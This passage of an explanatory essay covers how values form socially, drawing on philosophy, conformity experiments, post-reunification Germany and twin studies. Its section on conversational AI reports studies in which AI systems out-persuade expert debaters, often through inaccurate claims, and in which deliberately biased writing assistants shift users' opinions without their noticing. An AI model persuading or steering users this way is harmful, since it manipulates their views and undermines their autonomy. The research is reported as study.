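# Should human values be formed collectively or individually? Social influence, preference shaping and the long-term future

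## What does it mean to form values together or alone?

Value formation is how a person or group comes to hold, revise or drop values. Children take their first values from parents, teachers and others around them, and adults keep revising theirs when they emigrate, have children, change jobs or make new friends. Many people nevertheless think each person should decide for themselves what is worth living for, so people have long disagreed about how far value formation should be shared. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a question of freedom and community, and psychologists have measured how values change. More recently, some writers on the long-term future have asked whether humanity should work out its values before doing anything it cannot undo.

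### Value, preference, norm and belief

Suppose Lena is eating at her aunt's house, where there is a pork roast and a pot of lentils. Lena thinks that pigs suffer much as dogs do, which is a belief. She cares about sparing animals pain, here and everywhere else, which is a value. She would rather have the lentils than the roast, which is a preference. She also knows that her family has a norm: guests take at least one slice of whatever the cook is proudest of, and her relatives expect her to do the same.

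*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes beliefs, which concern how the world is, from values and preferences, which concern how it ought to be. If a biologist convinced Lena that pigs feel nothing, her belief would change and she might well eat the roast, but her compassion would stay the same.

Values are broader and more durable than preferences. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes them as beliefs that carry feeling and refer to desirable goals. They hold across situations and serve as standards for judging actions and people, and each person ranks them by importance. People rarely notice their values until two of them conflict. Lena may give no thought to compassion until she is served the slice of pork and has to weigh compassion against family custom. Schwartz and his predecessor Milton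 Rokeach, whose theories Steinert sets out in *Psychology and Value* (2023), use "belief" to mean a belief about what is desirable. This can mislead, so it is clearer to keep the word for claims of fact. Steinert also reports Kurt Lewin's older distinction between goals, which a person can reach, and values such as fairness, which a person can never finish achieving.

A preference is a comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y", where A is an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), that agent may be an individual or a collective. Preferences often depend on underlying motives, beliefs or habits. Someone who prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks may want a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. Lena's preference for lentils could come from compassion, a belief about cholesterol or habit, and an observer who sees only her plate cannot tell which.

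Norms are informal rules that depend on other people in a way that values do not. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Lena may therefore take the slice even if she thinks the custom is a bad one. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) imagines the last person left alive on earth, for whom norms no longer exist because nobody else remains to hold the expectations that sustained them. She contrasts conventions with a very religious man who wears a skullcap as a sign of his compact with God, whatever others wear. He would still have that reason if everyone else disappeared. So a group can keep up a norm that few of its members value, and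 a change in behaviour is poor evidence of a change in values.

### Causes, process and authority

When people call a value "collective", they may be describing where it came from, who reflects on it, or who has the final word on whether to keep it.

Lena learned compassion from a grandmother who let nobody strike an animal, and from a village that felt the same way. At twenty she spent a winter considering whether to keep eating meat, without discussing it with anyone, and then gave it up. The cause of her compassion was communal, but she reflected alone and made the final decision herself. Cause, process and authority can also combine in other ways. If she had joined a reading group, the process would have been shared, but the decision would still have been hers. A novice in a monastery might pray over the same question alone and then accept the abbot's ruling, in which case the process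 is solitary but the authority belongs to someone else.

Arguments go wrong when they treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. The village gave Lena her values, but it does not follow that the village may decide whether she keeps them. If she has the last word, that does not show she made her values unaided, or that she would reflect worse in company. Authority over conduct is also separate from authority over values. The aunt can ban meat from her kitchen, and the ban applies even to guests who see nothing wrong with meat.

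But the questions affect one another. If the village had burned every book that defended meat-eating and shunned anyone who doubted, it would matter little that Lena had the last word. People care how they came to want things as well as what they want. Franklin and colleagues call such attitudes "preference-change preferences". For example, a person may welcome a change in her wants that came from her grandmother's example, but object to the same change if a subliminal advertisement caused it. *The Value Change Problem*, a series about the design of AI systems, uses the terms legitimate and illegitimate value change for this difference.

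### Forming values and aggregating them

Groups also have to act, and for that they need some way of combining the values their members already have, which is called aggregation. Suppose Lena's family votes three to two for a roast at New Year. The vote decides what they eat, but all five still want what they wanted before. If they had spent the evening arguing about eating pigs, one of them might have come away with different values, whether or not they voted. Schools, sermons and debates can form values in this sense. A ballot only counts existing values, although the campaign before it may do a lot to form them.

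Combining individual rankings can fail to produce a group ranking even when each member's own ranking is consistent. Suppose Lena ranks lentils first, fish second and roast third. Her cousin ranks fish, then roast, then lentils, and the aunt ranks roast, then lentils, then fish. Two of the three prefer lentils to fish, two prefer fish to roast, and two prefer roast to lentils, so the majority's preferences form a circle. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. Recounting the votes will not resolve it, but conversation might, if it leads one of the three to change their ranking. One person's preferences can form a similar circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives the example of someone who compares boxes of Christmas ornaments by whichever colour differs most between them.

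"This society values tradition" could be a summary of what its members value or a description of the society itself. Steinert describes a disagreement among psychologists about which it is. Some think culture exists only in individual minds, while Schwartz treats a culture's values as a hidden feature of the society that puts pressure on its members through language, practices and expectations. Steinert also cites research suggesting that values vary more between individuals within a society than between societies. If that is right, a society's average is a weak guide to what any one member cares about.

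### Are values malleable?

Forming values together or alone is a real choice only if values can turn out differently. Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that they can. In her account, a new value may replace an old one, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals count morally and becomes vegetarian. A person may also add a value without losing any, for example by coming to prize compassion while still prizing courage. Or she may refine a value she already has, as when someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things comes to think it also rules out deceiving people in other ways. A shift counts as real change only if it shows in how the person reasons and acts, and if it could have gone differently. Someone forced at gunpoint to act against her values, for example, has not changed them.

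Ammann's main argument starts from the limits of human minds. Nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations they had never conceived of and have no settled stance on. To cope, they must take a stance, and this involves a change of values because they could not have held a stance on something missing from their picture of the world. One of her examples is modern contraception, which raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women that earlier generations had not faced in that form. For Lena, the new situation might be meat grown from cells in a vat.

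A defender of fixed values can say that the stance was latent all along. Ammann replies with the example of a child who hates violence. The child might grow into a pacifist, or into someone who wants a strong state with a monopoly of force because it keeps violence down. If experience decides between the two, the early inclination did not contain the result. If the outcome was fixed but hidden, the theory of latent values does not help predict it. Incomplete preferences raise much the same issue. The Stanford entry sorts them by how a person could complete them. Some gaps can be filled in exactly one way, which the person will find by reflecting. Others can be filled in several ways, and nothing settles in advance which it will be. Others cannot be filled at all, as when a person cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.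 Latent values would be gaps of the first kind, and Ammann in effect claims that many gaps are of the second.

Another objection is that only shallow values change, while deep ones stay fixed. If a man loses interest in a yellow box when he learns that it holds no more chocolates, he still likes chocolate as much as before. Similarly, someone who learns to love poetry may only have found a new source of pleasure. Ammann answers that one can always invent a fixed higher value to explain any change below it, but a theory that fits every possible change can't predict which one will happen. Knowing that someone seeks pleasure, for example, doesn't tell us whether he will come to like jazz.

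This is a good reply, but it also exposes a weakness in the argument from novelty. A general enough value can be used to rank things its holder never imagined. Someone who wants to cause the least suffering can rank vat-grown meat above pork without forming a new value. The argument therefore depends less on novelty than on the vagueness of most people's values. Lena's compassion, for example, is compatible with either view on whether eating flesh is disrespectful to animals when no animal died for it.

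Psychological studies support a moderate version of the claim. Steinert describes a study that followed police recruits, students of psychology and business, and migrants from Poland to Britain. Their values shifted to fit their new lives, and the migrants' values shifted most. But Schwartz and colleagues found that the fall of the communist regimes in Central and Eastern Europe had no significant effect on values there five or six years later. Surveys in this tradition measure how much weight people give to values on a standard list, so they are good at detecting changes in priorities but poor at detecting values not on the list.

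### What "better values" could mean

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. The nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze thought that values are objective and that people become aware of them through feelings of pleasure and pain. For a realist, better values are more accurate ones, and a whole society can be wrong about them just as it can be wrong about the age of the earth. Other people's judgements then count as evidence if those people reached them independently, but a thousand neighbours who all copied one preacher add little to what the preacher said.

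Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this kind. Many of them think value comes from the attitudes of whoever does the valuing. Wilhelm Windelband, quoted by Steinert, similarly remarked that without will and feeling "there is no such thing as value". An anti-realist can still call some values better than others, but only relative to some standard, such as the speaker's own values or consistency with the rest of what a person cares about. Lena can say that she improved when she gave up meat, even though her earlier self might have called it a decline by the values she held then. On this view, agreement with others may be worth having for the sake of peace or cooperation, but it is not a sign that anyone has found the truth.

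Realists and anti-realists can both use idealised values as a standard. These are the values a person or group would hold after reflecting under ideal conditions, which usually include full information, freedom from pressure and enough time to think. Values are then better the closer they are to the outcome of that process. A realist may treat the process as a route to the truth, while an anti-realist may treat closeness to its outcome as all that "better" means. Franklin and colleagues raise the difficulty that the conditions are themselves preferences about which preferences should count. Some people feel that their truest wants appear in the heat of life and not in calm reflection, and a procedure that favours calm discounts those wants from the start. Idealising a group's values also requires a choice between idealising each member separately and then combining the results, and imagining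 that the members reflect together. The two methods may give different answers.

### Three positions

Liberal individualists hold that each person should be free to form and revise their own values, and that institutions should protect that freedom. The usual point of reference is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which argues that government should secure and fairly distribute the liberties and resources people need to live lives they have freely chosen.

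Communitarians hold that values depend on communities and traditions, which therefore deserve active support, not just tolerance. Alasdair MacIntyre, Michael Sandel, Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer made the modern case in reply to Rawls, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* notes that it was others, mostly critics, who called them communitarians.

Defenders of the deliberative view think people should test and revise their values and policies by reasoning together as equals. They think a shared conclusion gets its legitimacy from the reasons people exchanged in reaching it, not just from how many people agreed beforehand.

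These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they address different questions. The Stanford entry distinguishes three communitarian claims: that the self is social, that community is valuable, and, as a matter of method, that moral reasoning must start within a tradition. A liberal can fully accept the first claim, because it concerns what shapes people, and still hold that individuals should decide what to value. The deliberative view is mainly about process. The positions conflict when someone has to yield, as when a community can survive only if its young people stay, or when a dissenter has heard all the reasons and remains unconvinced.

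Taylor has proposed that representatives of traditions with such differences look for human-rights norms they can all accept, without reconciling their deeper reasons. This would let them agree on norms without agreeing on values. The Stanford entry questions how far such agreement would extend. For example, two parties may both reject cruel punishment while one of them considers amputation a just penalty for theft.

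### Why long time spans raise the stakes

Until now, later generations have been able to revise most of what earlier ones valued. Value lock-in, a state in which one set of values controls the future and people can hardly change it, would end that. A mistake in those values would affect everyone who lived afterwards, none of whom had any part in forming them. If Ammann is right about limited minds, later people would also face situations on which those who formed the values had no stance.

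The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a page on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a proposed safeguard in which humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level and then work out what is of value before taking irreversible steps. Toby Ord has suggested spending centuries or more on this, and William MacAskill perhaps a million years. Critics object that making humanity that safe would itself require irreversible decisions. The proposal makes humanity as a whole responsible for the process, but it does not settle how much of the thinking people would do together, or who would make the final decision if they still disagreed at the end.

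## How much do other people already shape what a person values?

How much people should form their values together depends partly on how much they already do. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied social influence in nurseries, laboratories and reunified Germany. Few measured values directly. Most recorded what people said in front of others or how they answered survey questions about policy, and either can change while a person's values stay the same.

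### How values pass from one person to another

*Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) reviews experiments on how people learn what to want. It defines a value as anything a person wants for its own sake, which includes chocolate as well as honesty and is broader than the usual sense of a lasting standard. Suppose a child values chocolate at 10 and thinks opening the fridge has a 0.9 chance of getting her some. Opening the fridge is then worth 9 to her. If she hears that her brother has been eating the chocolate, she lowers the 0.9, which is a belief about means. Her values change only if she comes to want chocolate less, which lowers the 10.

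Reward and punishment can turn a means into an end. In one experiment that Rigoli and Lennon describe, researchers showed rats a visual cue just before giving them sugar water, then put them off the sugar water by pairing it with a chemical that made them ill. The rats had come to value the cue itself, and still pressed a lever repeatedly to see it, although no food came with it. Children can learn this way by watching others. In another experiment, children saw others receive a cue and then a reward. They later worked to get the cue themselves, even when no reward followed.

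Rigoli and Lennon's main historical example is the French serf of the High Middle Ages. The local lord punishes him for disobedience, and in time the serf comes to value obedience for its own sake. His neighbours learn the same lesson from seeing the punishment or hearing about it.

People can adopt others' values by imitation, without being rewarded for it. Researchers gave children aged three to five a plastic disc whenever they got a task right, but this made no difference to their performance. After the children watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children did to earn them, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli and Lennon propose that the children inferred that their peers wanted the discs and began to want them too.

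People are more likely to imitate someone who resembles them, is good at the task or has high status, and children also favour people who are trying to teach them. Rigoli and Lennon conjecture that people choose whose values to adopt in the same way. This would explain why serfs probably copied other serfs and not the nobles, who had more status but seemed to belong to another kind of humanity. It is also hard to tell whether someone has adopted a value or only a tactic. A man who copies a celebrity's haircut may have come to like the haircut, or may think it will make people like him. Rigoli and Lennon say that researchers do not yet know which usually happens.

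Instruction is the most visible channel, since parents, priests and teachers say outright what is worth caring about. In Rigoli and Lennon's account, it has no mechanism of its own and works partly through children's readiness to copy anyone who means to teach them, and partly through stories. A tale such as *Little Red Riding Hood* lets a child learn from a character's punishment. Lena's grandmother probably used every channel at once. She said that hitting animals was wrong, never did it herself, and was angry with anyone who did.

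Imitation leads to conformity, because most of the people anyone can observe belong to the majority. Rigoli and Lennon think this makes imitation a conservative force. When circumstances change what is rewarded, some people start to want new things, but the rest keep copying the majority, who have not changed yet. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, the surviving peasants could bargain harder with their landlords, and some historians argue that this is how they came to want freedom and autonomy. But in the early textile industry, many people kept the values of the guilds after new machines had made other values more rewarding. Researchers use mathematical models of cultural transmission to study where rules like imitation lead over many generations.

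The experiments support this theory's modest claims much better than its ambitious ones. In them, children learned to want plastic discs. It is plausible that people learn piety or compassion in the same way, but Rigoli and Lennon support this with historical examples rather than experiments, and they call some of this evidence speculation.

### When people hide what they want

A majority may also be less united than it looks, because social pressure can lead people to state preferences in public that differ from the ones they hold in private. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People who do this add to the pressure on everyone else, because they appear to support the prevailing view.

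Suppose ten households in Lena's village each give a pig for the yearly feast, and eight of them privately want to stop. Each of the eight has a threshold, the number of other households that must openly refuse before it will refuse too. The thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The other two households love the feast and will never refuse. Since no household is willing to refuse first, all ten keep giving, and a visitor would count ten supporters.

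Then one of the households with a threshold of 1 falls out with the butcher and refuses without waiting for anyone. The other household with a threshold of 1 now refuses too. Those two refusals are enough for the household with a threshold of 2, three are enough for the next, and so on until all eight have withdrawn. Hardly anyone's private wishes have changed, though the visitor might conclude that the village had undergone a moral revolution.

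A tiny difference in the thresholds could have prevented the cascade. If the household that needed two refusals had needed three, the refusals would have stopped at two, and the visitor would have thought only that a couple of families were being difficult. So cascades are very hard to predict from outside, even for someone who knows roughly how people feel. Kuran used this to explain why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including many of the people who brought it about.

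Kuran also thinks falsification can eventually change values. If nobody in the village ever argues against the feast, the children grow up without hearing the argument. Some of them will sincerely hold the view their parents only pretended to hold.

### Conformity in the laboratory

The best-known measurements of conformity come from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Each subject sat with six to eight others who were secretly working for Asch and who, on certain rounds, all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the subject spoke. His 123 subjects gave a wrong answer on 36.8 per cent of those rounds. Bond and Smith pooled 44 close replications and found an average error rate of 25 per cent. All these figures come from the review of earlier work in *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023).

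Franzen and Mader ran the experiment again with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus. Each subject answered fifth in a group of six, and the other five were confederates who gave wrong answers on six of the ten rounds. Subjects made almost no mistakes when the confederates were right. When the confederates were wrong, subjects gave a wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, ranging from 10 to 47 per cent across rounds. Franzen and Mader also paid about half of the subjects one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and the error rate in that group was 25 per cent. A franc is not much, so a larger reward might have reduced the errors further.

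The same groups then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. Franzen and Mader randomly varied which answers the confederates gave. When the confederates said yes to giving trade unions more power, 72 per cent of subjects also said yes, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said no. The figures for giving the federal government more power were 27 and 3 per cent. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

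Franzen and Mader note that this is close to the result for lines, but the two numbers measure different things. The 33 per cent is measured against a baseline where the group answers correctly and people are right nearly every time. The 38 points are the difference between people whose groups pushed them in opposite directions, and nobody answered without pressure. If the push was equally strong both ways, each one moved about 19 per cent of people. That is still a lot for five strangers who gave no reasons. But the questions were general and moderate, and Franzen and Mader note that many subjects may rarely have thought about them.

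All of this is public behaviour. The subjects spoke in front of the group, and the private questionnaire they filled in afterwards was about personality, so the results don't show whether anyone came to want stronger unions.

Other experiments come closer to measuring private opinion. Franzen and Mader describe one by Richard Crutchfield, in which people answered anonymously but saw what a group had supposedly answered. Of the 50 people under group pressure, 58 per cent agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19 per cent of the 40 who answered alone. Anonymity removes most of the embarrassment of standing out, so some of these people probably took the group's answer as a sign of what was right.

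In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi first asked people for their opinion on a local political issue. Some of them then discussed it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, and others read information that contradicted their opinion. Franzen and Mader report that 38 per cent of those who discussed the issue changed their opinion, compared with 8 per cent of those who only read. A discussion supplies arguments as well as pressure, and only 58 people took part, so the study can't show precisely how much each contributed. Some conformity does last, though. Mallinson and Hatemi cite work by Levitan and Verhulst, who found that people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had met a group that unanimously opposed them.

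Who the others are also seems to matter. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a replication of Asch's experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. This fits Rigoli and Lennon's suggestion that people copy those who resemble them. The review also includes a study of four- and five-year-olds in Canada, who relied on the majority more when learning about language than when working out what causes what. This makes sense, because a word means what most speakers use it to mean, whereas most people can be wrong about a cause. Realists and anti-realists disagree about whether values are more like words or causes in this respect.

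### Influence on a whole society

Germany was divided for more than forty years, far longer than the hour that laboratory groups meet. Because the border followed the occupying armies' zones rather than residents' views, *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used the division as a natural experiment. It compared East and West Germans' opinions after reunification on how much the state should do for people.

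East Germans wanted more from the state than West Germans did, and older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer, differed most from their western counterparts. In the working-paper version of *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) reported that the difference remained after they controlled for economic incentives, so it did not arise only because the East was poorer and had more to gain from redistribution. They also found that the two sides were growing closer, and calculated that the gap would take one to two generations to close.

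*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, 2023) found that East Germans still favoured redistribution more than West Germans did twenty-seven years after reunification. The two groups were still converging, but more and more slowly. There were also signs of the difference among people born after reunification, which suggests that parents were passing on views formed under communism.

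The comparison depends on East and West Germans having held similar views before the division. Many people also left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up, and those who disliked the system had more reason to go. If they did leave at higher rates, part of the gap would reflect who stayed rather than the effect of communism.

Preference falsification is a less likely explanation, because the answers still differed after 1990, when no regime was left to punish anyone for giving the wrong answer.

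How communism had this effect is uncertain. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln mention two possibilities, according to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from NBER, the American research organisation that published their working paper. Schools may have persuaded people of the virtues of communism, or people may have got used to the state doing a great deal. The second is closer to habit than instruction, and someone used to state childcare might want it to continue without caring more about equality than a West German does.

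So it is safest to say that the German studies measured opinions. A view on what the state should provide can rest on a value such as security, but also on a belief about who can be trusted to provide it. The gap between East and West is compatible with Schwartz's finding that the end of communism had no significant early effect on values, because the effects of living under a system for four decades can persist for years after it ends.

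*Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, better isolates the effect of instruction by examining a reform of the politics textbooks in Chinese senior high schools. The government had written down which attitudes it wanted the new books to produce, and it introduced the books province by province between 2004 and 2010. Students who started high school in a given year might therefore have the old books while those who started a year later in the same province had the new ones. In another province, both years still had the old books. The researchers measured the difference between the two years in each province, then subtracted the difference in the province that kept the old books from the difference in the one that switched. This removed the effect of anything that had changed for students everywhere.

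A survey of Peking University students compared those who had studied the new curriculum with those who had studied the old one. Those who had studied the new one had a more favourable view of how China is governed, had different views on democracy and were more sceptical of free markets, much as the government had intended. The evidence on behaviour was mixed.

These are also opinions, and Kuran's point applies to them fairly strongly because the students were answering questions about their government while living under it. The pressure to give the approved answer was presumably the same for all of them, so the comparison would cancel it out. But the students with the new books may also have known better what the approved answer was. All the students attended one of the most selective universities in the country, and people who do so well at school may absorb more of what it teaches than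 others do, or may be better at seeing through it.

### What limits the influence of others

If upbringing determined values, siblings raised in the same home should have very similar values. Researchers use twin studies to test how much upbringing matters. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, but both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike in their attitudes than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

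The simplest calculation uses two correlations, which measure how well one twin's answer predicts the other's, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). Suppose the correlation on some attitude is 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins. The gap of 0.2 comes from half of the genetic differences, so genes as a whole account for 0.4 of the variation between people. Genes therefore explain 0.4 of the identical twins' correlation of 0.6, and the calculation attributes the other 0.2 to the home they share. The remaining 0.4 of the variation comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including separate friends, separate experiences and measurement error.

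John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing applied this method to political attitudes in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005). They found that genes considerably influenced people's positions on political issues, and that the shared home influenced them less. The shared home mattered more than genes for which party a person identified with. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020) reviewed twin studies of values themselves in *Beyond culture and the family*, and also concluded that genes and unshared experiences explain more than the shared home does.

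Critics object to the assumption that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar surroundings. Parents, teachers and friends may treat identical twins more alike, and identical twins may spend more time together and talk each other into the same views. Either effect would make the genetic share look larger than it is.

But even if the estimates are right, they leave more room for social influence than they seem to. The calculation counts the influence of a twin's own friends, teachers and spouse as unshared experience, but that is social influence too. A twin study also explains only the differences between the people in it. If they all grew up in the same country at the same time, the results don't show the effect of what that country taught all of them. A twin study carried out entirely in East Germany might have found that genes explained most of the variation in support for the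 welfare state, but it would not have shown why average support was higher than in the West.

A second limit concerns age. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey asked whether adults keep revising their attitudes or form them early and keep them. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

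The two possibilities produce different patterns in people's answers over time. Suppose a woman is asked the same question about divorce in three interviews, and her first two answers are 3 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. If she revised her view between those interviews, her third answer should tend to be near 5. If she has a settled view and her answers vary randomly around it, the 5 is no better than the 3 as a guide to her third answer. One person's answers can't show which is happening, but the two patterns are easy to tell apart across thousands of people.

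On most questions, people's answers looked more like temporary shifts around a settled view than lasting changes. Lasting change was more common in younger people, and more common in public behaviour and beliefs about prominent issues than in private attitudes. Only some of the opinions and behaviour covered by Kiley and Vaisey's survey questions come close to values, but values are more durable than opinions, so there is little reason to expect them to change faster.

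Adults' settled views can still come from other people, since theories of early socialisation trace them to parents, school and friends made in youth. The stability of adult views shows either that influence weakens with age or that most adults live in surroundings that have stopped changing. The second reading fits the Polish migrants in Steinert's account, whose values shifted when their surroundings did. It also fits the older East Germans. If views set at twenty, another thirty years of communism should have changed them little, but the people who had lived under it longest differed most from West Germans. Communism may have kept shaping their views through adulthood, although they had also grown up under a harsher system than their children did.

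### Conversational AI as an influence

Hundreds of millions of people now talk and write with AI systems, a new source of influence that researchers have been able to study since 2023. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with a human or an AI system for about 15 minutes, then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

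Ordinary people shifted participants' ratings by 4.7 points relative to the comparison group. Elite debaters, some of them world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight hours, with cash prizes as an incentive. The AI systems shifted them by about 13 points. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

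The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed people's views more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

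This suggests that the conversations mostly changed beliefs. Participants heard an average of about 37 factual claims from the unrestricted AI, and a person who hears that many in favour of a policy can come to support it without changing her values. The study measured opinions on policy and, in its last experiment, behaviour. Professional fundraisers and an AI system each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

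Most of the effect on opinions then wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. Among these people, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation is very little exposure compared with forty years of living in East Germany, and the researchers think that much will depend on how often people talk to such systems.

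AI can also influence people while helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found the same in two further experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom did not notice that the suggestions were biased. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the project's final results appeared in March 2026 and covered topics such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. The surveys show that people's stated opinions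 changed, not just the text they wrote. But the experiments measured opinions soon after the task, and the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found is a reason not to assume that the change lasted.

The researchers in those experiments built in the bias on purpose. An assistant without such instructions could still make people's views more alike if it offers everyone the same few arguments, and AI systems do seem to draw on a narrow range. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays that people had written for a *New York Times* debate series with essays by five leading AI models on the same questions. Of the main arguments people made, 65.3 per cent were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' main arguments. Asking the models to be more varied only partly helped. The models wrote their essays without human co-authors, so the comparison doesn't show what people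 do with the arguments that models offer them.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an AI model however they liked. About half of the 55 let the model write much of the text. This group's essays resembled one another, and the share that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher than among people who wrote without AI. People who only consulted the model for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without AI.

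The finding about neutrality is weaker than it looks. Abdulhai and colleagues assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and those with no strong view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write the essay. An AI model also judged which essays were neutral. The heavy users said the essays were less in their own voice, which suggests that at least some of them still had views that were missing from the essays.

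Another large experiment, reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), found that AI made writers seem more confident and somewhat more extreme, rather than more neutral. In it, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions. An AI model then produced its own version, either from what the person had written or from just their rating of agreement, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 readers judged the writers' opinions and personalities without knowing which version they had. With AI, writers also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 characteristics that readers rated.

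The two results may differ because the tasks differed. Röttger and colleagues told the model which side the writer was on, and it argued that side more firmly. Participants in Abdulhai and colleagues' study could give the model an open question, and a model that isn't told which side to take may set out both. In either case, people's own differences show up less clearly in what they publish.

Several older findings support this, though not all of them concern opinions. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites a study in which AI suggestions led Indian writers to describe their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms, closer to how a Western writer might see them. By contrast, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Sourati and colleagues examined 880,000 texts and found that AI made the style more uniform while the core content stayed the same. If that holds generally,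 much of the convergence is in wording.

Still, participants in Röttger and colleagues' experiment preferred the AI's version to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Warning another group of writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme did not change how often they chose the AI's version. When new readers saw the paragraphs, the versions that most distorted the writers' opinions were also more persuasive. The AI's version of an opinion may therefore change what other people think even if the writer's own opinion stays the same.

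## When is it wrong to change what someone values?

A grandmother who teaches compassion and a government that rewrites the politics textbooks both change what young people care about, but few people would judge them alike. Philosophers have tried to explain the difference, and much of their work begins with cases in which people came to want little because they had never been able to get more, though nobody had set out to change them.

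### Wanting only what one can get

In La Fontaine's fable, a fox sees ripe grapes, cannot reach them and declares that they are too green. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, meaning one formed by adjusting what one wants to a restricted set of options. Elster uses the fox against utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, such a utilitarian sees no loss in his going without them. But the fox rejects them only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his preference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

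The fox could have admitted that the grapes were sweet and learned to like mushrooms instead, without holding a false belief. Elster objects to how the preference changes. As Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he thinks it changes unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, which is different from deliberately training oneself to want less.

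The economist Amartya Sen took up the idea because it undermines happiness as a measure of how well people live. Robeyns quotes his remark that a hungry, homeless and ill person can still be happy if she has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". A survey of happiness would then rank her as better off than a discontented rich man.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would always be. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached their village, they apparently did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards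 they kept flies off their food, washed more often and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

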